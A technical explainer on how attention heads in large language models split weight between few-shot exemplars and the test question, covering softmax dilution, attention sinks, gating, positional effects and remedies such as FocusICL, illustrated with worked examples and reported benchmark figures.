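# Attention to Examples and to the Test Question in Few-Shot Prompting of Large Language Models

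## What does a language model do with a few-shot prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To have it do a task, a user writes a prompt and the model continues it. A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples of the task, followed by the problem the model has to solve. Each example is called an exemplar, though many papers call it a demonstration or shot.

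Few-shot prompting spread with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model K examples, each with an input and its completion, and then one last input to complete. K was usually between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. The setting is called one-shot when there is a single example and zero-shot when there is only an instruction. The model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed, so any benefit from the examples comes from having them in the input. Researchers call this in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the term can also refer more broadly to the way a model's predictions improve as it gets further into any text.

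Exemplars that showed only questions and final answers did little for problems that need several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore put the working into each exemplar, making it a triple of input, chain of thought and output. With eight such exemplars, Google's PaLM model set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The method has since become a standard one, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Soon after it appeared, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the exemplars and simply began the answer with "Let's think step by step". This is zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Their accuracy figures for one OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-002, on GSM8K and on an easier arithmetic set called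 MultiArith, were:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| 8 exemplars, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| No exemplars, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| 8 exemplars with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

On GSM8K, the fixed sentence closed about four fifths of the gap between the first row and the last. The exemplars with working added another eight points. So a prompt with both exemplars and an instruction gives the model two sources for the same behavior, and a correct answer does not show which of them mattered.

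### A prompt and its regions

The following prompt has two exemplars with worked solutions, a test question (the question the model has to answer) and a one-line instruction. The table splits the prompt into regions, in the order the model receives them, and adds text that a model might generate.

| Region | Text |
|---|---|
| Exemplars | Question: A shelf holds 3 books. Mia adds 4 more. How many books are there? Answer: 3 books and 4 more make 3 + 4 = 7. The answer is 7. |
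| Exemplars | Question: Leo has 9 pens and loses 4. How many pens remain? Answer: 9 pens less the lost 4 leave 9 − 4 = 5. The answer is 5. |
| Template | Question: |
| Test question | A tray holds 6 eggs. Sam buys 2 trays and eats 3 eggs. How many eggs remain? |
| Template | Reason step by step, then state the answer. Answer: |
| Generated text | 2 trays hold 2 × 6 = 12 eggs. 12 − 3 = 9. The answer is 9. |

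The template is the wording that stays the same when the test question changes. In a chat system it also includes the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. The labels "Question:" and "Answer:" also occur inside the exemplars, so whether to count those as template is partly a matter of choice. Here they count as part of the exemplar that contains them. On that basis, and with every number and sign counted as a word, the exemplars have 60 words, the test question has 17 and the template has 10.

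### Tokens, layers and heads

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (12,288 of them in the largest GPT-3 model). The model keeps one vector for each position in the text, and each layer updates these vectors.

The model is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. One half of the original transformer read the source sentence, and the other half, the decoder, wrote the translation. Language models for general use keep only the decoder. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this decoder-only form as standard and lists the GPT, Gemini and Claude models as examples, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4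 and GPT-5.

Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network. The heads and the network add their outputs to the vector at the position they are working on. After each layer, that vector is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution.

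The feed-forward network handles each position separately. Only the attention heads carry information between positions, by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. So if the exemplars influence the answer at all, some head at a later position must give them weight. The smallest GPT-3 model has 144 heads that could do this (12 in each of 12 layers), and the largest has 9,216 (96 in each of 96 layers).

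### How one head spreads its weight

A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position. It multiplies the vector x by three matrices of learned numbers, and the results are the query vector q, the key vector k and the value vector v. To update position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

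The first formula is the scaled dot product. It gives a score that is high when query and key point in similar directions. Here d is the length of these vectors, 64 in the original transformer, so that the head divides by 8. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores made training harder. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights. They are all positive and sum to 1. The output of the head is then the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

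$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Another learned matrix maps this output back to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream. Normalization and position encoding aside, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still writes a head in this form. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two formulas have separate roles. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value vectors determine what information it takes.

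We can work through a small case by hand. Suppose the text has only four tokens: "7" from an exemplar, "eggs" from the test question, and "step" and "Answer:" from the template. The head is at the last token, "Answer:". The scores and two-number value vectors below are invented.

| Token | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (2, 0) | (0.39, 0) |
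| eggs | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 | (0, 2) | (0, 1.07) |
| step | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 | (1, 1) | (0.07, 0.07) |
| Answer: | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 | (1, 0) | (0.20, 0) |
| Sum | | 13.83 | 1.00 | | (0.66, 1.14) |

Each weight is the entry in the third column divided by that column's sum. The head's output is (0.66, 1.14), and the largest contribution to it, (0, 1.07), comes from "eggs". A region's share is the sum of its weights, which is 0.20 for the exemplars, 0.53 for the test question and 0.27 for the template.

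The weights must sum to 1, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If the score of "eggs" rose from 2 to 3, its weight would rise to 0.76 and the weight of "7" would halve to 0.10, even though the query and key that produce the score of "7" had not changed.

### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

Both sums above stop at position i, a limit called the causal mask. In practice, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that token's weight exactly zero. The word "trays" in the test question can attend to "Sam", "Leo" and everything else before it, but not to "remain", which comes later.

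The model applies the same rule in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once before writing anything. Every position gets its own row of weights in every head. If each word of the egg prompt were one token, each head would have 87 rows, the first with one entry and the last with 87. The exemplars' tokens attend to one another, and the test question's tokens attend to both the exemplars and the earlier part of the question. The model also stores the key and value vectors of every prompt token in every layer because later tokens need them for their own attention, as *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

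The model generates, or decodes, one token at a time. The row at the final "Answer:" gives the probabilities for the first generated token, say "2". That token takes position 88 and adds an 88th row, from which the model predicts "trays", and so on to the end. Each new row covers the whole prompt and everything generated so far, and the earlier rows do not change.

### What the question can read, and what the exemplars cannot

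In the egg prompt, the exemplars come before the test question. By the time the upper layers process the word "eggs" in the question, the residual stream at that position may already contain information that attention heads in lower layers moved there from the exemplars. Information can't move from the question back to the exemplars, so the vectors at the exemplar positions are the same whether the question is about eggs or trains.

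Companies that run these models make money from the fact that the model processes few-shot examples without attending to the question after them. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes prefix caching, in which a server stores the key and value vectors for text that begins many prompts, such as a set of few-shot examples, and reuses them for each new request to the same model. This reuse would give wrong results if the vectors for the examples depended on the question.

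The position of the exemplars can also affect the answers. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved blocks of five exemplars to different places in the prompt without changing their wording. On question-answering tasks, putting the block after the test question instead of just before it, the usual place, changed over 30% of the predictions without improving accuracy. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did better on GSM8K with the exemplars at the end. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the mask, because moving the block changes which text comes right before the answer.

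A cleaner test is to give the model the same prompt twice, so that every token in the second copy can attend to the whole prompt in the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tried this on seven commercial models, asking them to answer without written reasoning. Repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so length was not the cause. In multiple-choice tests, the gain was larger when the options came before the question, as one would expect if the problem is that those options cannot attend to the question. When the models reasoned step by step first, most of the benefit disappeared (5 wins, 1 loss, 22 ties), perhaps because such reasoning often starts by restating the prompt. *PARTREP* (2026) kept most of the gain on newer models, including Gemma 4, by repeating only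 the tokens that were hardest to predict.

### The inference from low weight

The rows of a head form an attention map, a grid with one row for each reading position and one column for each token read, with color showing the weight. People have hoped to learn from such maps since the transformer appeared, when Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret and printed examples.

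For the egg prompt, again with one token per word, the exemplars would fill the first 60 columns, and the rows from 88 down would belong to the generated answer. If the first 60 columns were nearly blank in those rows, while the test question and the instruction line stood out, the model would be putting low weight on the exemplars as it writes. That would not necessarily mean the model ignores them, though *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) drew that inference about recent strong models solving mathematics problems.

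The premise is about attention weights, which anyone with access to the model can read off for a given head and set of rows, but the conclusion is about how the exemplars affect the answer. If the model ignores the exemplars, it should write much the same solution to the egg problem when the ones about books and pens are removed or replaced with nonsense.

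## What decides how weight is split between the examples and the question?

In any one row of a head's attention map, the split depends on how high each region's tokens score and how many tokens each region has. If the examples have many more tokens than the question, they can receive more total weight even when the question's tokens score much higher.

### The split in one head

Take the row at position i and add up the exponentiated scores of the exemplar tokens (E) and of the test question's tokens (Q) separately:

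$$S_E=\sum_{j\in E}e^{s_{ij}},\qquad S_Q=\sum_{j\in Q}e^{s_{ij}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{S_E}{S_E+S_Q}$$

The number λ is the exemplars' share of the combined weight on the exemplars and the question. It excludes the template, where some tokens draw heavy weight regardless of their content. In the four-token example above, λ is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 0.27. The exemplars' region share was only 0.20 because its total includes the template's weight.

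Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, use λ to separate the head's output into two parts. The trick is to divide each region's sum of value vectors by that region's own total and then multiply by the same total outside:

$$o_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in E}e^{s_{ij}}v_j+\sum_{j\in Q}e^{s_{ij}}v_j}{S_E+S_Q}=\lambda\,o_E+(1-\lambda)\,o_Q$$

Here o_E is the head's output if it attended only to the exemplars, and o_Q is its output if it attended only to the question. In the four-token example, these are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their mixture is (0.54, 1.46). Adding exemplars increases S_E and therefore λ, which reduces the question's contribution even though the question is unchanged.

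Linear attention, a variant that drops the softmax, has no such competition. It multiplies each value vector by the plain dot product of query and key:

$$o_i^{\text{lin}}=\sum_{j\in E}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j+\sum_{j\in Q}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

The two sums do not share a denominator. If the scores in the four-token example served directly as weights, "eggs" would contribute 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4) with or without the exemplar.

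The difference bears on an earlier argument by Damai Dai and colleagues (2023) that in-context learning is formally equivalent to fine-tuning, meaning further training on the examples. They dropped the softmax to simplify the algebra, and the exemplars' sum then looks like an update added to the model's parameters. If this account were complete, more exemplars should help much as more training data does. Yuan and colleagues reply that the omitted softmax is what could make extra exemplars harmful.

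### Counting tokens

Suppose that each exemplar has 150 tokens and the test question has 60. If all tokens have the same score, λ is simply the exemplars' fraction of the tokens. Now take a head that prefers the question, so that the exponentiated score of a question token is on average 20 times that of an exemplar token. With n exemplars,

$$\lambda=\frac{150n}{150n+20\times 60}$$

| Exemplars | λ, equal scores | λ, question tokens 20 times higher | Weight per question token in the second case |
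|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 11% | 1.48% |
| 8 | 95% | 50% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 93% | 0.12% |

A factor of 20 corresponds to a lead of 3 in the score, since e³ is about 20. The same factor could also come from a single question token with a lead of about 7, if the other 59 score no higher than the exemplars. Either way, the head clearly favors the question, but the question gets only half the weight with eight exemplars and 7% with 100.

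A region's share of the weight means little without the token counts. The same head could seem to put little weight on the exemplars in one prompt and most of it on them in another, only because the token counts differ. In the egg prompt, the exemplars have 60 of the 87 words, so a head that weighted every word equally would give them 69% of the weight. A head that gave 40% to the exemplars and 40% to the question would give each question word, on average, 3.5 times as much weight as each exemplar word (2.4% against 0.7%).

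The table assumes that added exemplars score like the earlier ones, which need not hold. If a head's query matches only one kind of token, an exemplar without that kind of token adds almost nothing to S_E. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) gives a bound for the unfavorable case. If m other tokens score within Δ of the best one, the best one's weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

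To keep half of the weight against m other tokens with equal scores, a token must score ln m higher than they do. That gap is 7.1 for the 1,200 tokens of eight exemplars and 9.6 for the 15,000 tokens of 100 exemplars. Because the required gap grows slowly, a head that scores one number in the question far above other tokens can keep much of its weight on that number even with many exemplars.

### Do more exemplars crowd out the question?

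Yuan and colleagues looked for this dilution in LongChat-7B, an open model from 2023 that accepts 32,000 tokens. To test it on questions it could not have seen in training, they invented a task called CountA, in which the model counts how often the letter A occurs among five candidates. As they added examples, the average weight on each token of the test question fell.

That result follows almost directly from how softmax works, since new tokens take weight from the question unless the head's scores for the question rise fast enough to make up for them. The more important claim is that the lost weight leads to worse answers, and CountA fits that claim poorly. For two other models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, choosing the number of exemplars on a validation set gave exactly the same accuracy on CountA as using all 448. Extra exemplars did hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro in five of the seven subject areas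 of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, but they can also do harm in other ways, such as by showing methods that don't suit the question.

To test the role of attention more directly, Yuan and colleagues gave LongChat 100 exemplars and added blank spaces, which carry no information about the task, to the end of each one. As they added more blanks, the model put less weight on the question and its accuracy fell. They concluded that dispersed attention caused the drop in accuracy.

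Blanks take up weight, but they also make the input longer, move the exemplars further from the question, and make the text look odd. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted up to 30,000 whitespace tokens between the facts of a problem and the question about them, and both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B got worse. Putting the whitespace before the facts, so that facts and question stayed together, still lowered performance by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. When they masked the filler, so that it got zero weight and couldn't dilute anything, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K still dropped from 86.1% to 66.5% with 30,000 masked tokens.

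The masked test may not prove that length hurts without any competition for attention, because masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, of a kind that doesn't occur in training (Liu, 2026, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*). In one of Liu's tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find one code in a long text. It was right 96% to 99% of the time when 32,000 tokens of neutral filler were visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time when the same filler was masked.

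Liu's results also count against the blank-space test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of whitespace. Both fillers added the same number of tokens, so whitespace itself must lower the score, either because it draws far more weight than ordinary words or because it disturbs the model in some other way. Liu did not measure attention in this comparison.

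Blanks do not always hurt performance. In *Structured Prompting*, Hao, Sun and colleagues (2022) padded groups of examples to equal length and compared blanks that the model could attend to with padding that it could not. On five datasets, BLOOM-7B averaged 71.2% with visible blanks and 72.1% with masked padding, while FairseqLM-6.7B scored 75.7% and 75.6%. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that using irrelevant sentences to lengthen each item in a list from about 136 tokens to 326 hardly changed success rates when the number of items stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that blanks hurt LongChat, but it does not establish that the lost weight caused the harm.

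### Which competing text matters?

Liu's main experiment gives better evidence on competition because it records weight and accuracy in the same trials. Each text contains a target sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and ends with a question about that code. Liu surrounded the target with either neutral filler or sentences of the same form about other things. The nouns came from a short list, so some of these sentences also gave a code for the river by chance.

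In 126,473 trials with five models of up to 3 billion parameters, the weight on the target sentence predicted the loss much better than the text's length did. In each model, the logarithm of that weight accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of the length accounted for 2% to 8%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The weight could therefore fall to about half its value in a short text before this model's answers got worse.

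A few-shot prompt resembles these texts, since its exemplars have the same form as the test question but ask about different things. Sentences that were similar in this way had little effect on accuracy, which stayed at 97% to 100% in texts of up to 2,048 tokens where no other sentence mentioned the river's code. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one sentence gave the river a different code.

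We can't learn much about attention from those failures, though, because nothing in the text marks which of the two codes is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Liu also did not test whether changing the attention weights changes accuracy, and calls the evidence predictive rather than causal.

### Changing the formula

If dilution is the problem, a direct remedy is to multiply the exponentiated scores of the question's tokens by some factor c before normalizing:

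$$\lambda'=\frac{S_E}{S_E+c\,S_Q}$$

This is the same as adding ln c to each of those scores. At least three proposed methods do this, and all of them also process the exemplars in separate groups.

The first method was Structured Prompting, by Hao and colleagues, who wanted to use 1,000 exemplars with models that accepted only 2,048 tokens. They divided the exemplars into M groups, ran each group through the model separately, and let the test question attend to the stored keys and values of all the groups. With M groups, S_E is about M times as large as with one, so they set c to M. For the head in the table, eight exemplars in four groups of two would then get 1,200 / (1,200 + 4 × 1,200) = 20% of the weight, the same share that two exemplars would get in an ordinary prompt.

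Hao and colleagues describe the factor as repeating the question's tokens M times. Unlike the literal repetition that Leviathan and colleagues tested, this gives tokens nothing new to attend to, since all the imaginary copies have the same keys and values. The models performed much worse without the factor, and setting it to M generally worked better than nearby values. Using five groups instead of one raised the average score of BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model, from 75.9% to 77.4% on ten datasets.

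*MateICL* (Ahmed, Wenbo and Liu, 2025) uses a smaller factor. It multiplies the question's attention weights by b after the softmax and then normalizes them again, which is equivalent to setting c = b. The value of b is 2 for up to three groups. Beyond that, it grows by one for every three groups, reaching 5 at nine groups and 8 at 18. Applied to the even split in the table, b = 2 would lower the exemplars' share from 50% to 33%.

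Their experiments include something close to a direct test of dilution, because one of the comparison methods uses the same separate groups but leaves the weights alone. Across seven text-classification tasks, LLaMA-7B averaged 79.7% with a single group. With nine groups, it averaged 64.6% when the weights were left alone and 83.0% when the factor was added. The two nine-group results use the same exemplars and question and differ only in the split, which makes them much stronger evidence than the blanks. Still, the nine groups share one set of position numbers, which doesn't happen in an ordinary prompt, so the result may not carry over to exemplars placed one after another.

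More weight on the question is also not always better. In text classification with 18 groups on BLOOM-7B1, MateICL averaged 79.2%, while Structured Prompting, which put a factor of 18 on the question, averaged 76.5%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that such a large factor makes the model neglect the examples.

### What FocusICL changes

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, FocusICL, changes both sums in the formula. It first filters the exemplars by finding the lowest-scoring tokens in each row, up to a chosen fraction of the prompt, and masking those that belong to exemplars. This reduces S_E only slightly, because low-scoring tokens contribute little to it. For the head in the table, filtering out 40% of the tokens of eight exemplars would lower λ from 50% to no less than 38%.

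The effect of masking tokens depends on which ones are masked. When Yuan and colleagues masked the 40% of tokens with the lowest weight, LongChat's accuracy on CountA rose from 79.04% to 85.68%. Masking a random 40% cut accuracy to 35.00%. When they masked the 40% with the highest weight, the model only repeated the word "nobody".

FocusICL then divides the exemplars into T batches. The model attends to each batch together with the question, and adds up the T outputs in proportion to the total exponentiated score behind each. Write S_k for the sum over the exemplars in batch k, and N_k and N_Q for the corresponding sums of value vectors, each multiplied by its exponentiated score. The totals cancel:

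$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{S_k+S_Q}{\sum_m (S_m+S_Q)}\cdot\frac{N_k+N_Q}{S_k+S_Q}=\frac{\sum_k N_k+T\,N_Q}{\sum_k S_k+T\,S_Q}$$

The question now counts T times, so the batching is equivalent to using Structured Prompting's factor with c = T. Yuan and colleagues tested the full method on five benchmarks, including GSM8K and CountA, with 80 to 448 exemplars. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | All exemplars | Number of exemplars chosen on a validation set | FocusICL |
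|---|---|---|---|
| LongChat-7B | 51.28% | 52.04% | 56.06% |
| Vicuna-7B | 59.23% | 59.87% | 62.37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.10% | 82.48% | 83.11% |

FocusICL helped every model, but it helped the strongest one least. For Llama-3-8B, choosing a better number of exemplars would alone have given about two thirds of the gain.

Batching also prevents exemplars in different batches from attending to one another, so it is hard to credit the whole gain to the new split. *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2023) builds the same restriction into a model to make it faster. On GSM8K, with 80 exemplars, LongChat was most accurate (12.28%) with batches of eight, which correspond to a factor of 10. Batches of two raised the factor to 40, and accuracy fell to 10.46%, below the 11.00% without batching. Yuan and colleagues suspect that exemplars in such small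 batches interact too little for the model to work out the task.

### Newer models

LongChat, Vicuna and LLaMA-7B date from 2023, and Llama 3 and Qwen2 from 2024. There seem to be no published tests of Structured Prompting, MateICL or FocusICL on models from 2025 or 2026. In text classification, MateICL's factor added 8.0 points for LongChat but only 1.4 for Llama-3-8B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B, so there is little reason to expect large gains on newer models.

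Newer models can also do well with many exemplars and no remedy. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 exemplars with worked reasoning. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were unstable on reasoning tasks and often got worse as the number of exemplars grew. Qwen3, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, mostly improved on mathematics. Qwen3-14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.18% with 16 exemplars to 73.07% with 128. All of these models use softmax attention, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Either the newer models' heads give the question enough extra weight to offset the added exemplars, or the lost weight matters less than what a model does with the exemplars. Chung and colleagues did not measure attention, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

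Other recent work tries to reduce dilution through training. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that raised the average weight on the content of a 4,096-token prompt from 13.5% to 41.4%. *Learning to Focus* (2025) changes the attention mechanism to be more selective and reports large gains on classification tasks with many exemplars.

It is also possible to take the exemplars out of the prompt altogether. The mixture formula can be rewritten as

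$$o_i=o_Q+\lambda\,(o_E-o_Q)$$

so that the exemplars' effect is a shift away from what the head would output for the question alone. This is exact only in the first layer, before the exemplars have changed the question's own vectors. Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, measured the total shift in each layer by running the same questions with and without exemplars. They then fitted a linear function that predicts the shift from the attention output for the question alone, and merged it into the model's parameters.

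Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 2026 model, averaged 61.0% on 12 classification tasks without exemplars, 68.5% with exemplars in the prompt and 70.4% with the learned shift instead. With the shift, no exemplar tokens compete with the question for attention. But the shift comes from prompts in which exemplars did compete, so it also reproduces, at least roughly, the effect of whatever attention they took from the question.

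## Which tokens draw weight regardless of what they say?

In most language models, attention heads give much of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such a token an attention sink. To save memory when running a model on endless text, software can store keys and values for only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced the original four tokens, so the position of these tokens mattered much more than their content.

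### A head with nothing to retrieve

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head puts its weight on the marker that starts the text. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, and spreading them evenly would add the average of all value vectors to the residual stream, which is noise for this head's function. The marker has the smallest value vector in the example, so attending to it adds very little.

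The four-token example from earlier shows the effect. Put a start marker in front of it, with a score of 5 and a value vector of (0, 0). Since e⁵ is 148.4 and the other four exponentiated scores add up to 13.83, the marker takes 91% of the weight. The head's output shrinks from (0.66, 1.14) to (0.06, 0.10). But λ, the exemplars' share of the weight on exemplars and question, stays at 0.27, because all four tokens shrink by the same factor. In general, if token 1 is the sink,

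$$o_i = a_{i1}v_1 + (1-a_{i1})\,\tilde o_i$$

where õ is what the head would output without the sink. When v₁ is close to zero, the factor 1 − a₁ works like a volume control for the head. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the weight on the sink in these terms, as an implicit gate.

The causal mask makes the first token a natural place for attention to collect regardless of content. Every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that attention therefore never brings it information from other tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how it gets high attention scores. A few early feed-forward networks give the token some extremely large values, which persist in the residual stream. Normalization makes the resulting vector nearly identical across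 prompts, so the token's key hardly varies, and many heads learn queries that point toward that key.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether softmax is responsible for attention sinks by training small models of about 60 million parameters with different attention formulas. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its weight on average.

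| Attention formula | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra learned key whose value vector is zero | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not sum to 1 | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.24% | 3.74 |

Attention sinks nearly vanished when the attention weights did not have to sum to 1, and returned when they did. When an extra key was added, the sink moved to it in 73% of heads. When that key instead had a fixed value vector of length 20, almost no heads used it, and in some the sink returned to the first token. This is good evidence that heads need somewhere to put weight without changing their output much.

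Sinks are also common in full-sized models. By the same 30% criterion, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 99% of the heads of Llama-3-8B, and in 91% when the text was random tokens. Barbero and colleagues used a threshold of 80% of the weight, which 46% of heads met in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% met in Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that large models need sinks to stop information from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt altered the vectors of other tokens much more when the start marker was missing.

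Removing a sink does harm even though the sink adds little to the output. In the four-token example, removing the marker would make every other weight almost 12 times as large. Barbero and colleagues removed the start marker from a small model that had always seen one in training, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If the first exemplar in a prompt contains the sink, an experiment that masks that exemplar can therefore do damage unrelated to the exemplar's content.

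### Where to count the sink

Whether it does depends on the model. Some models put a special marker before the prompt. Without one, the sink usually forms on the first ordinary token, which in the egg prompt is the "Question:" of the first exemplar. Suppose that a head at the final "Answer:" gives the sink 70% of its weight, the rest of the exemplars 9%, the test question 15% and the template 6%. The region shares then depend on a bookkeeping choice:

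| Treatment of the sink | Exemplars | Test question | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted with the exemplars | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Counted with the template | 9% | 15% | 76% |
| Removed, rest rescaled | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The same row of attention weights could support a claim that the model attends mostly to the exemplars or that it barely attends to them, depending on whether the sink is counted. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights gives the fairest comparison between exemplars and question, but it hides how active the head is. A head with 99% of its weight on the sink can have the same rescaled shares as one with 10% there.

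This becomes a problem when researchers average over heads. Suppose one head gives the sink 98%, the exemplars 1.8% and the question 0.2%, while another gives them 20%, 8% and 72%. Rescaling each head before averaging puts the exemplars at 50%, while averaging first and then rescaling puts them at 12%. The lower figure probably better reflects the heads' combined contribution, since the head with 98% on the sink adds almost nothing, though a proper answer would also account for the value vectors.

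Later tokens can also be sinks. Gu and colleagues cite earlier findings of sinks on periods and line breaks, and exemplars usually contain many of both.

### Learned sinks and gates

Some newer models have a built-in substitute for the sink. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give each head a learned number s and add eˢ to the denominator of the softmax, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains:

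$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights on the actual tokens now sum to less than 1, and the remainder has no column in the attention map. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. It suggests that the model uses the first token's value vector to add a constant, which the learned number cannot do.

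A gate removes attention sinks more effectively. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position. A head can then add almost nothing to the output without putting its weight on a sink. With the gate, the average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gated models also predicted text slightly better.

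So a low exemplar share means something different in a gated model, where the first token no longer takes half of the attention weight. An attention map can also overstate the exemplars' influence. It may show 40% of a head's weight on them while the gate, which the map leaves out, cancels nearly all of the head's output.

### Why the question gains from coming last

The test question usually comes right before the answer, with the exemplars further back. In some models, distance alone lowers a token's attention score. MPT models, for example, use a scheme called ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between a token and the position attending to it. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per token and a head otherwise scores all tokens equally. If eight 150-token exemplars are followed by a 60-token question, the question gets 45% of the combined weight on the exemplars and question,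 compared with 5% without the penalty. If the question came first, it would get less than a thousandth of 1%.

Llama models use rotary encoding instead, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The attention score then depends on distance but has no fixed penalty for it, and any preference for recent tokens has to come from training. Xiao and colleagues found such a preference in the two lowest layers of Llama-2-7B, while the layers above favored the first token. They tested sentences of only 16 tokens, so this is weak evidence of how the model treats an exemplar a thousand tokens away.

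Because the question comes last, its tokens can also attend to the examples, so some of the attention weight on the question may carry information from them.

### The "structural attention tax"

Wording and layout might also attract weight. In *The Structural Attention Tax*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied prompts that contain knowledge-graph facts written as triples, such as "lygodium IsA fern genus". They argue that the triples' format draws weight away from the exemplars, whether or not the facts are relevant.

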